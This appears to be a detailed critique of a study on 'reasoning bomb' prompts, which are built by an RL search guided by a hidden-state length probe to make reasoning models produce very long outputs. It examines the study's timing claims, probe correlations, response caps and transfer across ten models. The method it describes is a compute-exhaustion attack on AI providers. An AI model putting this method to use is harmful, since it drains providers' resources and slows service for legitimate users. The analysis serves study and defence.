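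If each prompt produced the same length of reasoning on every run, taking logarithms wouldn't change the correct ranking of prompts, because a greater length has a larger logarithm. The ranking can change when the length varies between runs. For example, prompt A might always produce 8,000 tokens, while prompt B produces 500 or 30,000 with equal chance.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 8,000 | 15,250 |
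| Mean of log(length + 1) | 8.99 | 8.26 |
| Length with that logarithm | 8,000 | about 3,900 |
| Length reward | 1.49 | 1.13 |

The mean of a set of numbers is the single guess with the smallest squared error. A probe fitted to many prompts like B would therefore learn to predict the mean logarithm, 8.26, and the search would prefer A. The search would prefer B only if B's long answer exceeded about 127,800 tokens.

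This doesn't match the attacker's goal, which Liu and colleagues define as the highest expected cost to the provider. They approximate cost as proportional to the number of tokens, which makes B nearly twice as damaging as A. The squared term in their decoding formula is on average seven times as large for B as for A.

The labels understate B's length further because every run is stopped at 16,384 tokens. This lowers B's measured mean from 15,250 to 8,442, barely above A's, and its mean logarithm to 7.96. So even a probe fitted to raw lengths would miss most of B's advantage.

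Prompts as erratic as B may be rare in practice. When the researchers ran their finished prompts three times each, half the gap between the longest and shortest runs averaged 14% to 16% of the mean length, depending on the search. For puzzles from the same model before training, the average was 20%. The logarithm may have helped select steadier prompts, but the limit on answer length also reduces variation, because runs that reach it all stop at the same length.

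### Can the surrogate take 0.2 milliseconds?

In the earlier timing test on eight A100 processors, direct measurement took up to 191 seconds per prompt and 601.6 seconds for all seven prompts. Liu and colleagues report that the surrogate took 0.19 to 0.22 milliseconds per prompt and 1.37 milliseconds in total. Based on the totals, the surrogate was about 439,000 times faster.

When reporting these times, the researchers describe the surrogate as a pass through the 32-billion-parameter model followed by the small network, but 0.2 milliseconds is far too short for that pass. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model's weights occupy 64 gigabytes, all of which the processors have to read from memory. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second for this type of 80-gigabyte A100. At that rate, one processor would need 31 milliseconds to read the weights, and eight sharing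 the work perfectly would need 3.9 milliseconds.

Scoring many prompts together would spread the time spent reading the weights across them, but the arithmetic would still take too long. A pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The puzzles that Qwen3-8B wrote before training averaged about 170 tokens, so one puzzle takes about 11 trillion operations. NVIDIA lists a peak of 312 trillion operations per second for one A100 at this precision, so eight would need at least 4.4 milliseconds per puzzle. In 0.2 milliseconds, they could process fewer than eight tokens. Compressing the weights to four bits each would reduce the minimum time for both reading and arithmetic to about 1 millisecond, which is still five times too long.

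The direct measurements support the same conclusion, since each new token takes one pass through the weights. If the answer to the strongest prompt had 16,384 tokens, the server took about 12 milliseconds per token. Even at 32,768 tokens, the highest limit the researchers set for open models, it would have taken 5.8 milliseconds per token.

They most likely timed only the small network, using hidden states they had already computed. A network with 5.8 million weights could plausibly run in 0.2 milliseconds. That would be the right figure for a company predicting the lengths of its customers' requests, because its server has to compute the hidden states anyway. A searcher who runs the model only to score prompts also has to count the forward pass that computes them. The table gives the recalculated speed-up for several assumed pass times.

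| What the surrogate's time includes | Time per prompt | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 0.2 ms | 439,000 |
| Network and a pass on eight A100s at peak speed | 4.6 ms | 19,000 |
| Network and a pass taking 12 ms | 12.2 ms | 7,000 |
| Network and a pass on one A100 at peak speed | 35 ms | 2,500 |

The diversity term requires another pass, through an embedding model with about a quarter as many parameters, so the full reward would take somewhat longer still. This extra time is consistent with the claim that the surrogate is constant-time.

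The error is large, but it makes little difference to the speed of a whole search. On their project page, Liu and colleagues call the figure of 4.39 × 10⁵ a "training speedup", although it leaves out the time needed to write candidates and update the model that writes them. If that work took two seconds per candidate, a trial would take 88 seconds with direct measurement, which averaged 86 seconds over the seven prompts, and just over two seconds with the surrogate. The surrogate would make the search about 44 times faster if scoring took 0.2 milliseconds, and about 43 times faster if it took 35 milliseconds.

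Even these figures are for measuring one prompt at a time. The server could answer all eight candidates in a group at once, in little more time than the longest answer takes. That would reduce the average time per direct measurement, and therefore the surrogate's advantage.

### The cost of the labels

The timings also leave out the 1,000 answers that the source model had to write before the probe existed. At an average of 86 seconds each, these would take about 24 hours if the server handled them one at a time. The true figure is probably lower, because the puzzles came from a model that the search had not yet trained, and the server could have answered many at once. Running direct measurements in parallel would make them faster too, so the comparison still roughly holds.

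If labelling a prompt takes as much compute as measuring a candidate directly, the probe starts to save compute after about 1,000 candidates. After 10,000, it has used about a tenth of the compute that direct measurement would have, and after 100,000, about a hundredth. The compute saved on scoring therefore depends mainly on how many candidates the searcher scores with the same probe, and hardly at all on the time per score.

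Liu and colleagues describe each search step as scoring one group of eight candidates, or about 1,200 candidates per search. If they used the same probe for all three searches, it replaced about 3,600 direct measurements with 1,000 labels, a 3.6-fold saving. The saving would be larger if they scored several groups at each step, as they may have done. Candidates also produce longer answers as a search succeeds, so measuring them directly would take more computation than labelling the original puzzles. Still, the overall saving in this study was probably much closer to tens of times than to hundreds of thousands.

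### What a response cap does

Providers can limit the harm from such prompts by capping the length of every answer. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated server that ran on eight A100s and handled requests in order of arrival. The ordinary requests came from 100 short factual questions, and the hostile ones from ten prompts that their search produced. The table shows how many ordinary requests the server completed per minute, first with no hostile traffic and then with hostile prompts making up 10% of requests.

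| Cap in tokens | No hostile traffic | 10% hostile | Fall | Hostile share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,192 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,768 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

The hostile requests replaced ordinary ones, so throughput would have fallen by 10% even if they had taken no longer to answer than ordinary ones. The rest of the loss came from the extra time they took. Judging by the shares of computing time, a hostile request took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one at the highest cap, but only 3.4 times as long at the lowest.

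The throughput figures look rather noisy. Without hostile traffic, the server completed more requests under the 32,768-token cap than under the 16,384-token cap, although a higher cap can't make answers shorter. If hostile prompts used 64.3% of the computing time, ordinary throughput should have fallen by about that much, unless the ordinary questions in the mixed run happened to be quicker to answer. A lower cap clearly helps on both measures, but the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

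On their project page, Liu and colleagues also suggest that providers store answers to known attack prompts and train models to reason less on similar prompts. Both measures depend on recognising an attack, whereas a cap limits the compute used by any single request, even one from a new attack.

A cap also cuts off legitimate answers, but the simulation barely shows this effect because its ordinary questions need so little reasoning. Liu and colleagues warn that very low caps are often impractical for reasoning models and note that providers frequently allow 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. A cap of 4,096 tokens would have truncated nearly half of the responses in the reasoning data that Arif and colleagues sampled.

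## What do the reported correlations show?

Liu and colleagues checked their probe by comparing its predictions with measured reasoning lengths. They did this for the puzzles they had fitted it to, for the validation puzzles, and for the lengths produced by a second open model, Qwen3-32B. In each case, they left out puzzles whose reasoning reached the 16,384-token limit.

| Data | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the right order |
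|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting puzzles, source model | 0.7485 | 0.7818 | 0.5883 | 0.7942 |
| Validation puzzles, source model | 0.5635 | 0.5928 | 0.4172 | 0.7086 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5563 | 0.5916 | 0.4164 | 0.7082 |

The validation figures are probably a little too high, since those puzzles helped to select the network.

### Where the 0.75 comes from

The probe's correlation falls much more when the puzzles are new than when the model is new. In their summary, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7485 for the source model and about 0.56 for transfer, a difference that combines both changes. On the source model, the correlation drops by 0.185 between the fitting puzzles and the validation puzzles, to 0.5635. Switching to the other model lowers it by only another 0.007, to 0.5563, for a total fall of 0.192. Similarly, the share of correctly ordered pairs falls by 8.6 percentage points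 with new puzzles and by 0.04 points with the new model.

The 0.75 correlation is therefore of little relevance to a search, which generates new prompts. The correlation on validation puzzles better indicates how well the probe scores new prompts, at least while they still resemble the original puzzles.

Liu and colleagues don't report which puzzles they used for Qwen3-32B, which adds uncertainty to the comparison between models. If some of the puzzles were also used to fit the probe, the overlap would have raised the correlation and made the drop from changing models look smaller than it was.

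The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of variance in the measured lengths explained by a best-fit straight line from predicted to measured lengths. Variance is the average squared distance of the measured lengths from their mean. The share is 56% for the fitting puzzles, 32% for the validation puzzles and 31% for Qwen3-32B. On the validation puzzles, the line leaves 68% of the variance unexplained, and its typical error is 83% of the error from guessing the mean every time (√(1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.83). The probe's own errors could be larger, because the line is fitted using those same measured lengths. Because of the noise ceiling, no predictor could explain all of the remaining variance.

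The probe predicts the logarithm of the length, but the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation from logarithms or from token counts. It is therefore unclear whether the variance refers to log length or to length itself, and the two results can differ considerably. The other three columns depend only on order, so they are the same either way.

The 0.56 also looks low beside the 0.84 that Sheng and colleagues found on held-out MATH questions, using related models and the same 16,384-token limit. The probes may differ in quality, but the difference in questions probably matters more. MATH runs from easy problems to hard ones, whereas the puzzles all came from one small model instructed to make them hard. A predictor that can tell easy problems from hard ones gets a higher correlation when the data contain plenty of both than when nearly all are hard,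 even if it is equally good in both cases. A correlation depends on the data as well as the predictor, and the choice of data causes the two largest problems with these results.

### One result in two columns

Kendall's correlation and the share of correctly ordered pairs look like two separate findings, but each can be calculated from the other. Suppose that a set of prompts forms P pairs, and that no two prompts have the same predicted length or the same measured length. The probe orders C pairs correctly and D pairs wrongly, so C + D = P. Then

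- share in the right order: a = C/P
- Kendall's correlation: τ = (C − D)/P

Since D = P − C, the second line becomes τ = (2C − P)/P = 2a − 1, which rearranges to

a = (1 + τ)/2.

The reported figures fit this formula exactly. For the fitting puzzles, (1 + 0.5883)/2 = 0.7942. For the validation puzzles, (1 + 0.4172)/2 = 0.7086, and for Qwen3-32B, (1 + 0.4164)/2 = 0.7082. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, point out the same equivalence in machine translation research, where the share of correctly ordered pairs was for several years the standard way to compare automatic scores with human ones. The accuracy and correlation columns therefore give the same evidence on different scales. An accuracy of 71% sounds better than a correlation of 0.42, perhaps because readers forget that guessing would score 50%.

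The Spearman correlation adds little to the Kendall correlation. No exact formula links the two, but for bell-shaped data either can be estimated closely from the other. A Kendall correlation of 0.4172 would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.591, and Liu and colleagues report 0.5928. On the fitting puzzles, the expected value is 0.784 and the reported value is 0.7818. The table therefore effectively has one measurement of ranking and one of straight-line fit for each set of data.

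The exact match also implies that Liu and colleagues calculated "direction accuracy" over all pairs of puzzles, including the easy ones between a very weak puzzle and a very strong one. They describe their puzzles as ordered from weaker to stronger, to imitate a search whose prompts keep improving, so they could instead have measured how often the prediction rose from one puzzle to the next. That figure would have been separate evidence about small improvements, but it would be very unlikely to equal (1 + τ)/2 to four decimal places on three datasets.

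The formula fails when there are many ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that the usual versions of Kendall's correlation give no credit for correctly predicting that two items are equal. In its example, one scorer gets 1 pair out of 15 wrong and another gets 6 wrong, yet these versions rate the first scorer about the same as the second or worse. Token counts below the limit rarely coincide, so the data that Liu and colleagues kept has few ties. The full data would have had enough to cause a problem, because every answer stopped at the limit has the same recorded length. If the answers to 40 out of 200 puzzles had reached the limit, 780 of the 19,900 pairs would have been tied.

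### The answers that never finished

Liu and colleagues excluded the puzzles that reached the limit, citing the cost of running the experiment. This is understandable, since nobody knows how long those answers would have been. But these are the puzzles that a search for long reasoning is meant to find, and the correlations don't show how the probe scored them.

Take eight invented puzzles, of which five finish and three reach the limit. They form 28 pairs.

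| Pairs | Number | In the right order if the probe scores the unfinished puzzles highest | In the right order if it scores them lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished puzzles | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| One finished, one unfinished | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Two unfinished puzzles | 3 | unknown | unknown |

Both probes score 70% when the unfinished puzzles are excluded. On the 25 pairs whose true order is known, the first scores 88% and the second 28%. The first would be very useful to a search and the second would be worse than guessing, but the published figure would be the same for both.

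The exclusion could have made the probe look worse than it is, because narrowing the range of lengths usually lowers a correlation, and puzzles that run to the limit may well be easy to recognise. It could also have removed the probe's worst mistakes, such as short puzzles that look harmless but send the model into a loop. The paper doesn't report how many puzzles were excluded. Two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, averaged about 12,000 and 11,400 reasoning tokens on a separate batch of 150 puzzles from the same untrained generator, with a limit of 32,768. If the source model behaved similarly, enough puzzles probably exceeded 16,384 tokens for their exclusion to affect the correlation.

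That share must have grown during the search. The finished prompts from the three searches averaged 17,995, 19,263 and 17,727 reasoning tokens across eight reasoning models. All three averages are above the greatest length at which anyone had compared the probe with a measurement. On Qwen3-32B alone, the averages were 14,565, 22,725 and 18,450. The researchers did not test the finished prompts on the source model, so its averages are unknown.

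The validation thus covers the kind of data the search started with but leaves out much of what it produced by the end. By then, the reasoning was longer than any answer in the validation data, and the prompts came from a model that reinforcement learning had pushed towards whatever the probe scores highly. Sorting the original puzzles from weak to strong imitates the increase in length up to the limit, but not the change in the prompts, because the generator produced all of those puzzles before training.

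### Ranking inside a group of eight

The search algorithm subtracts each group's average from its eight scores, so it learns only from differences within a group. The correlations in the table pool all the puzzles and therefore mix differences within groups with differences between groups.

In the following invented example, a probe scores one group early in a search and another late in it. Lengths are in thousands of tokens.

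| Candidate | Early: measured | Early: predicted | Late: measured | Late: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 8.2 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 | 15.2 | 13.2 |

The probe correctly predicts that the late prompts are stronger on average. Its average prediction is 5 for the early group and 11.2 for the late one, and both match the actual averages. Within each group, it ranks the prompts no better than chance, with 14 of the 28 pairs in the correct order and a Pearson correlation of 0. In both groups, the prompt it scores highest is actually the second weakest.

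Pooling the sixteen candidates gives a very different result, a correlation of 0.56. Each measured length's distance from the overall average has two parts, the distance of its group's average from the overall average (3.1 either way) and its own distance from the group's average. The predictions split in the same way. The products of the measured and predicted group parts add up to 16 × 3.1² = 153.8. The products of the individual parts add up to 0 because the measured and predicted parts are unrelated. The squared distances from the overall average add up to 153.8 + 120 = 273.8 for both the measured lengths and the predictions, so the pooled correlation is 153.8/273.8 = 0.56. The probe correctly orders 58 of the 64 pairs that compare an early candidate with a late one. Together with the 28 correct pairs inside the groups, that makes 86 out of 120, or 72%.

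Those figures nearly match the reported 0.56 and 71%, even though the probe in this example would give the search nothing to learn from. The example's numbers were chosen to match closely, and the paper gives no evidence that the real probe is this bad within groups. The example shows only that the published figures are compatible with such a probe.

The same thing happens with real data. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compares automatic scores for translations with human ones. Each sentence in its English–German data has translations from more than twenty systems, and the translations of one sentence form a group. One automatic scorer uses only the original English sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score, and its correlation within groups is 0.000. Its pooled correlation is 0.262, which puts it 13th out of 26 scorers and ahead of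 BLEU, a long-established measure that does use the translations. A scorer can achieve this pooled correlation just by recognising which sentences are harder to translate.

Pooling can also make a scorer look worse. In the same data, the scorer COMET-22 has a pooled correlation of 0.311 but an average correlation of 0.381 within groups. So we can't conclude from the length probe's pooled correlation that its correlation within groups is lower.

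There are reasons to expect a lower correlation within a group of candidates than across the pooled data. The puzzles in the fitting and validation data covered a range of topics, and if some topics lead to longer reasoning than others, a probe can raise its pooled correlation just by detecting the topic. The eight candidates in a group answer the same instruction and come from the same model at the same stage of training, so they are likely to vary less in length than the validation puzzles do. In one of the three searches, candidates in the same group also remained quite similar in wording, with an average similarity of 0.69 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

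The effect of a smaller range is easy to estimate if the probe's errors are equally large everywhere. Let r be the pooled correlation and k the spread of true lengths within a group, as a fraction of the spread across the validation data. The correlation within the group is then

kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

With r = 0.56 and k = 0.5, this gives a correlation of 0.32. For normally distributed data, the share of correctly ordered pairs would drop from about 69% to about 60%. The errors may not be equally large everywhere, and nobody has published k for these searches, so 0.32 only illustrates how far the correlation could fall.

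Liu and colleagues argue that their search relies mainly on ranking and direction within a group, so it matters much less if the predicted lengths are far from the true ones. They take the rank correlations and the direction accuracy of 0.71 to 0.79 as direct support for the reward.

The first half of this reply is right. A probe that overestimated every logarithm by the same amount would leave the search unchanged, because subtracting the group's average removes the error. On this argument, even the absurdly long predictions at the end of the searches do no harm by themselves. A search can work despite a lot of miscalibration, although the algorithm uses the sizes of the differences between scores as well as their ranking. A candidate that scores far above the other seven gets a stronger push than one that narrowly comes first.

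The second half of the argument doesn't follow. The paper argues that ranking within a group is what matters, so it should report a correlation within groups, but it doesn't. The figures it cites rank puzzles across the whole set, and the highest, 0.79, comes from the puzzles used for fitting.

Such a check would need no more data than the existing one. A group of eight takes eight direct measurements, so 25 groups would take 200, the size of the original validation set. Correlations from single groups would be erratic, because one unusual value among eight can change the result completely. To avoid this, Dilanni and Deutsch propose taking the differences in score and in human judgement between every two items in the same group, then calculating a single correlation over the differences from all the groups. This uses the whole dataset without comparing items from different groups. In the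 invented example, this correlation is 0.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compares several pieces of reasoning that a model wrote for the same question and finds that shorter reasoning generally goes with more accurate answers. Because the comparison is within a single question, differences in difficulty between questions can't produce this correlation.

### Checks missing from the appendices

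The appendices to *ReasoningBomb* describe the probe's data and fitting in some detail, but they add nothing to the validation beyond the figures in the table. They omit the number of puzzles left after the exclusion, any number for Qwen3-32B, and confidence intervals, which would show how much the correlations might change with a different sample of puzzles.

The standard formula for normally distributed data gives a rough 95% interval for the validation correlation of 0.56. The interval is about 0.46 to 0.65 if all 200 validation puzzles remained, and about 0.41 to 0.68 if only 100 did. The correlation of 0.75 on the fitting puzzles lies above both ranges, and the drop on new puzzles is too large to attribute to chance.

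The comparison between models is less certain. Two separate samples of 200 puzzles could produce a gap of 0.007 even if the true correlations differed by 0.13 in either direction. The margin would be narrower if both models answered the same puzzles, because the choice of puzzles would then affect both correlations. The table is best read as showing hardly any loss, but a moderate loss is quite possible. Whether we should expect the models to agree at all depends on what the probe has learned to detect, which the next section discusses.

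The paper also lacks a baseline that predicts from the puzzle text alone. Merzouk and colleagues found that a problem's length and wording accounted for half of a probe's advantage on school arithmetic, and the share could be higher or lower here. The researchers could have computed this baseline without running any reasoning model again, since they already had the puzzles and the measured lengths. If a simple text predictor had also reached a correlation of 0.5, the search would have little need for hidden states or for white-box access to a 32-billion-parameter model.

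*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) shows how much this sort of control can change a correlation. It tests whether the estimated dimensionality of models' reasoning is related to the difficulty of programming problems. For reasoning models, the median correlation was −0.41, but it was 0.03 after the researchers removed the part of the estimate that the length of the reasoning could explain. They also calculated 95% intervals from 1,000 random resamples of their data. Liu and colleagues could similarly have removed the part of their probe's output that the puzzle's length and vocabulary explain, then correlated the remainder with reasoning length.

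The most informative check would have compared the probe's score for each finished prompt with the model's behaviour on it, to show how well the reward tracked behaviour at the end of the search. The researchers had already run all 450 finished prompts, 150 from each search, three times each on Qwen3-32B, with a limit twice as high as in the validation. They needed only the probe's scores, which take 450 passes through the source model and no further answers.

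## Does a prediction made with one model hold for another?

Liu and colleagues write that their probe transfers from its source model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to Qwen3-32B, where its predictions have a correlation of 0.556 with measured lengths. They also show that the prompts from their searches work on ten other models. Neither result implies the other. A searcher can reuse one model's scores, labels or finished prompts on another model, and each kind of reuse needs its own evidence.

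| What carries over | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | A score from the source model's hidden states predicts what the target does | Scores and direct measurements of the target, on the same held-out prompts |
| Labels | Transcripts and judgements from the source can train a probe on the target's hidden states | The new probe's scores, compared with judgements of the target's own replies |
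| Prompts | Prompts found with the source also work on the target | Direct measurements of the target on those prompts and on similar prompts from before the search |

A score might rank ordinary prompts correctly for the target, while a search that maximises it ends with prompts that have no effect on the target. Prompts might also work on every model simply because they are hard, even if the score that selected them was barely better than chance. Labelled transcripts from the source model contain that model's own failures, so a probe trained on them may learn to recognise a failure that has already happened without learning to predict when the target will fail. A later section covers Jao and Lampinen's test of this, which uses labels from a smaller model's audits.

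### Whose hidden states did the probe read?

When they report the Qwen3-32B result, Liu and colleagues don't say which model's hidden states they fed into the probe. They could have used the source model's hidden states and compared the predictions with Qwen3-32B's lengths, or used Qwen3-32B's own hidden states. The probe would run on either, because both models use vectors of 5,120 numbers.

The test is much more likely to have used the source model's hidden states than the other model's. Each model learns its own internal representation during training, so the number in position 3,000 of one model's vector need not mean anything similar in another's. A probe that multiplies each position by weights fitted to the source model should produce something close to noise on a different model's hidden states, but the correlation was only 0.007 lower than on the source model's validation puzzles.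 The searches also use only the source model's hidden states, so this is the version of the test relevant to them.

If so, the result shows that one set of scores predicts the output lengths of two models about equally well, but not that a probe fitted to one model works on another's hidden states.

The two models are also closely related. DeepSeek made the source model by training an older Qwen model on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B is a later Qwen model of the same size, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a different architecture. A third Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the puzzles. A test on a model from another developer would give better evidence about transfer to a closed target.

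The probe's correlation falls only from 0.5635 with the source model to 0.5563 with Qwen3-32B, which suggests that the probe detects something that affects both models rather than something particular to the source. Suppose instead that it predicts how long the source typically reasons about a puzzle, and that this helps with Qwen3-32B only as far as the two models' typical lengths agree. The probe's correlation with Qwen3-32B would then be its correlation with the source multiplied by the correlation between the two models' typical lengths. For the loss to be this small, those lengths would have to correlate at 0.99, assuming that both models vary equally from run to run. Two separately trained models are unlikely to agree so closely. However, the margin of error is wide, and a true loss of 0.13 would lower the required correlation to a more believable 0.77.

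### Hard for one model, hard for all

The obvious candidate is difficulty. If hard puzzles make every model reason for longer, a probe that detects difficulty will predict every model's lengths.

Suppose difficulty explains 60% of the variance in each model's lengths, and the rest is specific to that model. Suppose also that the probe's score correlates with difficulty at 0.72 and with nothing else. Its correlation with each model's lengths is then 0.72 × √0.6 = 0.56. This matches the reported figures for both models, even though the score contains no information specific to either.

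Liu and colleagues' own measurements show that difficulty strongly affects how much a model writes. They gave seven open models 100 short factual questions and 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, and gave three commercial models about a tenth of each set. No search had optimised either set. All ten models wrote more for the competition problems, from 1.8 times as much for GPT-5 to 69 times as much for Kimi-K2.

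But a prompt that produces a long output from one model doesn't always do so from another. Prompts from an earlier attack, labelled ICL in the paper, produced an average of 31,498 tokens from MiniMax-M2, 2,555 from Qwen3-32B and 1,067 from DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts evidently exploit a weakness in one model that others lack, and a probe that measures only difficulty would miss them.

A partial correlation can separate these explanations. It measures how closely two quantities correlate once the part of each that a third can predict has been removed. With s for the score, y for the target's length and z for a third model's length on the same prompt, it is

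(r_sy − r_sz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_sz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where r_sy is the ordinary correlation between s and y, and so on.

In the invented case, r_sy and r_sz are both 0.56, and any two models' lengths correlate at 0.6. The partial correlation is 0.34, even though the score reflects only difficulty. One other model's length is a poor measure of difficulty, so controlling for it removes only part of difficulty's effect. Controlling for the average length from six other models instead lowers the partial correlation to 0.11.

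The control will never remove all of the shared difficulty, so the researchers should calculate the partial correlation for both the source model and Qwen3-32B. If the probe detects only difficulty, the two correlations should be about equal. A clearly higher correlation for the source model would mean that its hidden states contain information about its own reasoning.

They should also control for the puzzle's length and wording. If the correlation holds under that control but not under the one for other models, the hidden states are useful, but mainly as a sophisticated measure of difficulty.

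Most of the data needed to test this already exist. Liu and colleagues ran 150 puzzles from the untrained Qwen3-8B three times each on Qwen3-32B and six other open models, although two of the six don't reason before answering. They would still need to score the puzzles with the probe, which takes one pass each, and run them on the source model, which wasn't among the ten they tested.

If the probe turned out to measure difficulty, that would help an attacker find prompts that work on closed models, but it would be more of a concern for an auditor looking for the weaknesses of one particular model.

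### The same prompts on ten models

It is easier to check whether the prompts transfer, because Liu and colleagues measured this directly. The table compares their finished prompts with 150 puzzles that Qwen3-8B wrote with its reasoning switched off, before any training. Both groups came from the same instructions. The first two columns of figures give the average number of output tokens, including the final answer. The ratios divide the average for each search's prompts by the average for the 150 puzzles. The searches differ in the maximum prompt length they allowed.

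| Model | Untrained prompts | 256-token search | Ratio, 256 | Ratio, 128 | Ratio, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 14,469 | 24,024 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 21,133 | 30,924 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 15,952 | 22,597 | 1.42 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,958 | 4,148 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,721 | 21,538 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 | 15,949 | 21,646 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
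| Claude 4.5 | 20,465 | 24,701 | 1.21 | 0.93 | 1.37 |
| Nemotron-3 | 23,692 | 28,537 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 1.36 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2,303 | 2,688 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5 | 6,400 | 6,783 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.01 |

Every ratio is above 1 for the 256-token search, as are 29 of the 30 across all three searches. The prompts clearly transfer, but the gain is much smaller than the paper's headline result, a six- to sevenfold increase over everyday questions. Most of that increase was present before training, because asking a small model for hard puzzles is enough to produce prompts that draw very long answers.

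The three searches used the same source model, and they don't consistently show a higher ratio for Qwen3-32B, which is related to it. Qwen3-32B's ratio is the highest in the 256-token search, the second-highest in another and the second-lowest in the third. The effect also appears in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which have no separate reasoning phase. This is easier to explain if the prompts set demanding tasks than if they exploit something specific to the source model's reasoning.

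Several of the ratios are uncertain. To limit the load on commercial services, the researchers again sent them only a tenth of the prompts, about 15 from each group. GPT-5's average answer lengths for the two groups differ by 383 tokens, while half the gap between its longest and shortest answers to the same prompt averaged 1,337 tokens for the optimised prompts and 2,123 for the untrained ones. Its ratio of 1.06 is therefore compatible with no effect. The 32,768-token limit on open models also lowers some ratios. Nemotron-3 already averaged 23,692 tokens on the untrained prompts, so its ratio couldn't exceed 1.38.

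The ratios also depend on the baseline. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, and the puzzles it wrote in that mode before training drew somewhat shorter answers. Against that baseline, the ratios for the 256-token search range from 1.26 for Kimi-K2 to 1.94 for Qwen3-32B, and GPT-5's rises to 1.42.

These comparisons test the whole pipeline, so they don't isolate the effect of the surrogate reward. Before the search, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on 100 selected puzzles for each length limit, some of which another model had rewritten to fit the limit. The search then rewarded diversity as well as predicted length, and penalised prompts that broke the rules. Any of these steps could have changed the length of the target models' answers.

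Measuring prompts from the fine-tuned generator before reinforcement learning would show how much the search added. Repeating the search with a length predictor that reads only the text would then show how much of that gain depended on hidden states. A ratio above 1 on a closed model can't show that hidden states helped, because a crude measure of difficulty could have guided the search to similar prompts.

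### Agreeing on the answer, disagreeing on the reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether findings about the inside of one model also apply to another that usually gives the same answers. It covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, and most of the work used BoolQ, a collection of true-or-false questions about short passages. The paper didn't study answer length or train probes.

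Their starting point is a quantity that they can calculate for open models and for some closed ones. A model turns its final hidden state z into a score for each possible next token by multiplying z by a vector for that token. The logarithm of the token's probability is this score minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the log-probability of "false" from that of "true" removes the constant, leaving

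ℓ = z · v,

where v is the difference between the two tokens' vectors. This quantity, the log-odds, is positive when the model favours "true". A provider that reveals the probabilities of the likeliest tokens therefore reveals one measurement of the hidden state, even if it keeps the rest secret.

The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. They call this change an attribution because it measures how much the answer depended on that sentence. In an invented example, two models start with log-odds of 3. Deleting the second sentence lowers the first model's log-odds to 0.5 and the other's to 2.9. The models give the same answer, but only the first model's answer depends much on that sentence.

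For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the squared correlation between the models' log-odds, and between their attributions. The median was 0.718 for log-odds and 0.451 for attributions. Shuffling the attributions gave 0.175, and repeating the measurements gave at least 0.913, so the median for attributions was a little over a third of the way from the shuffled result to the most that noise allows. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions dropped to 0.168. Across seven evaluation settings, log-odds agreed better than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

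The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour. The full paper qualifies this conclusion by separating the questions by correct answer.

| BoolQ questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
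| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Much of the 0.718 arises because capable models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones. Within either group, the models' rankings of statements by certainty match far less closely. The same pooling problem affects the length probe's correlations. It has little effect on attributions, because subtracting one set of log-odds from another cancels the gap between the groups.

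The last two rows reverse the original finding, but the reversal is smaller than it appears. Keeping only questions that both models answer correctly removes many of the differences in log-odds, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. The safest reading is that the models agree moderately on reasons whether or not the questions are pooled, and that when they are pooled, agreement on answers overstates agreement on reasons.

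### Similar internals, different causes

Chlenski and colleagues also compared hidden states and attention in five open models. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and researchers often treat heavily weighted tokens as the ones that matter. The table shows how well each measurement agreed between models, and how much of another model's attributions it explained. Both columns give median squared correlations on BoolQ.

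| Measurement in an open model | Agreement with another open model | Share of another model's attributions explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 | 0.002 |
| Size of the change in hidden state when a sentence is deleted | 0.843 | 0.108 |
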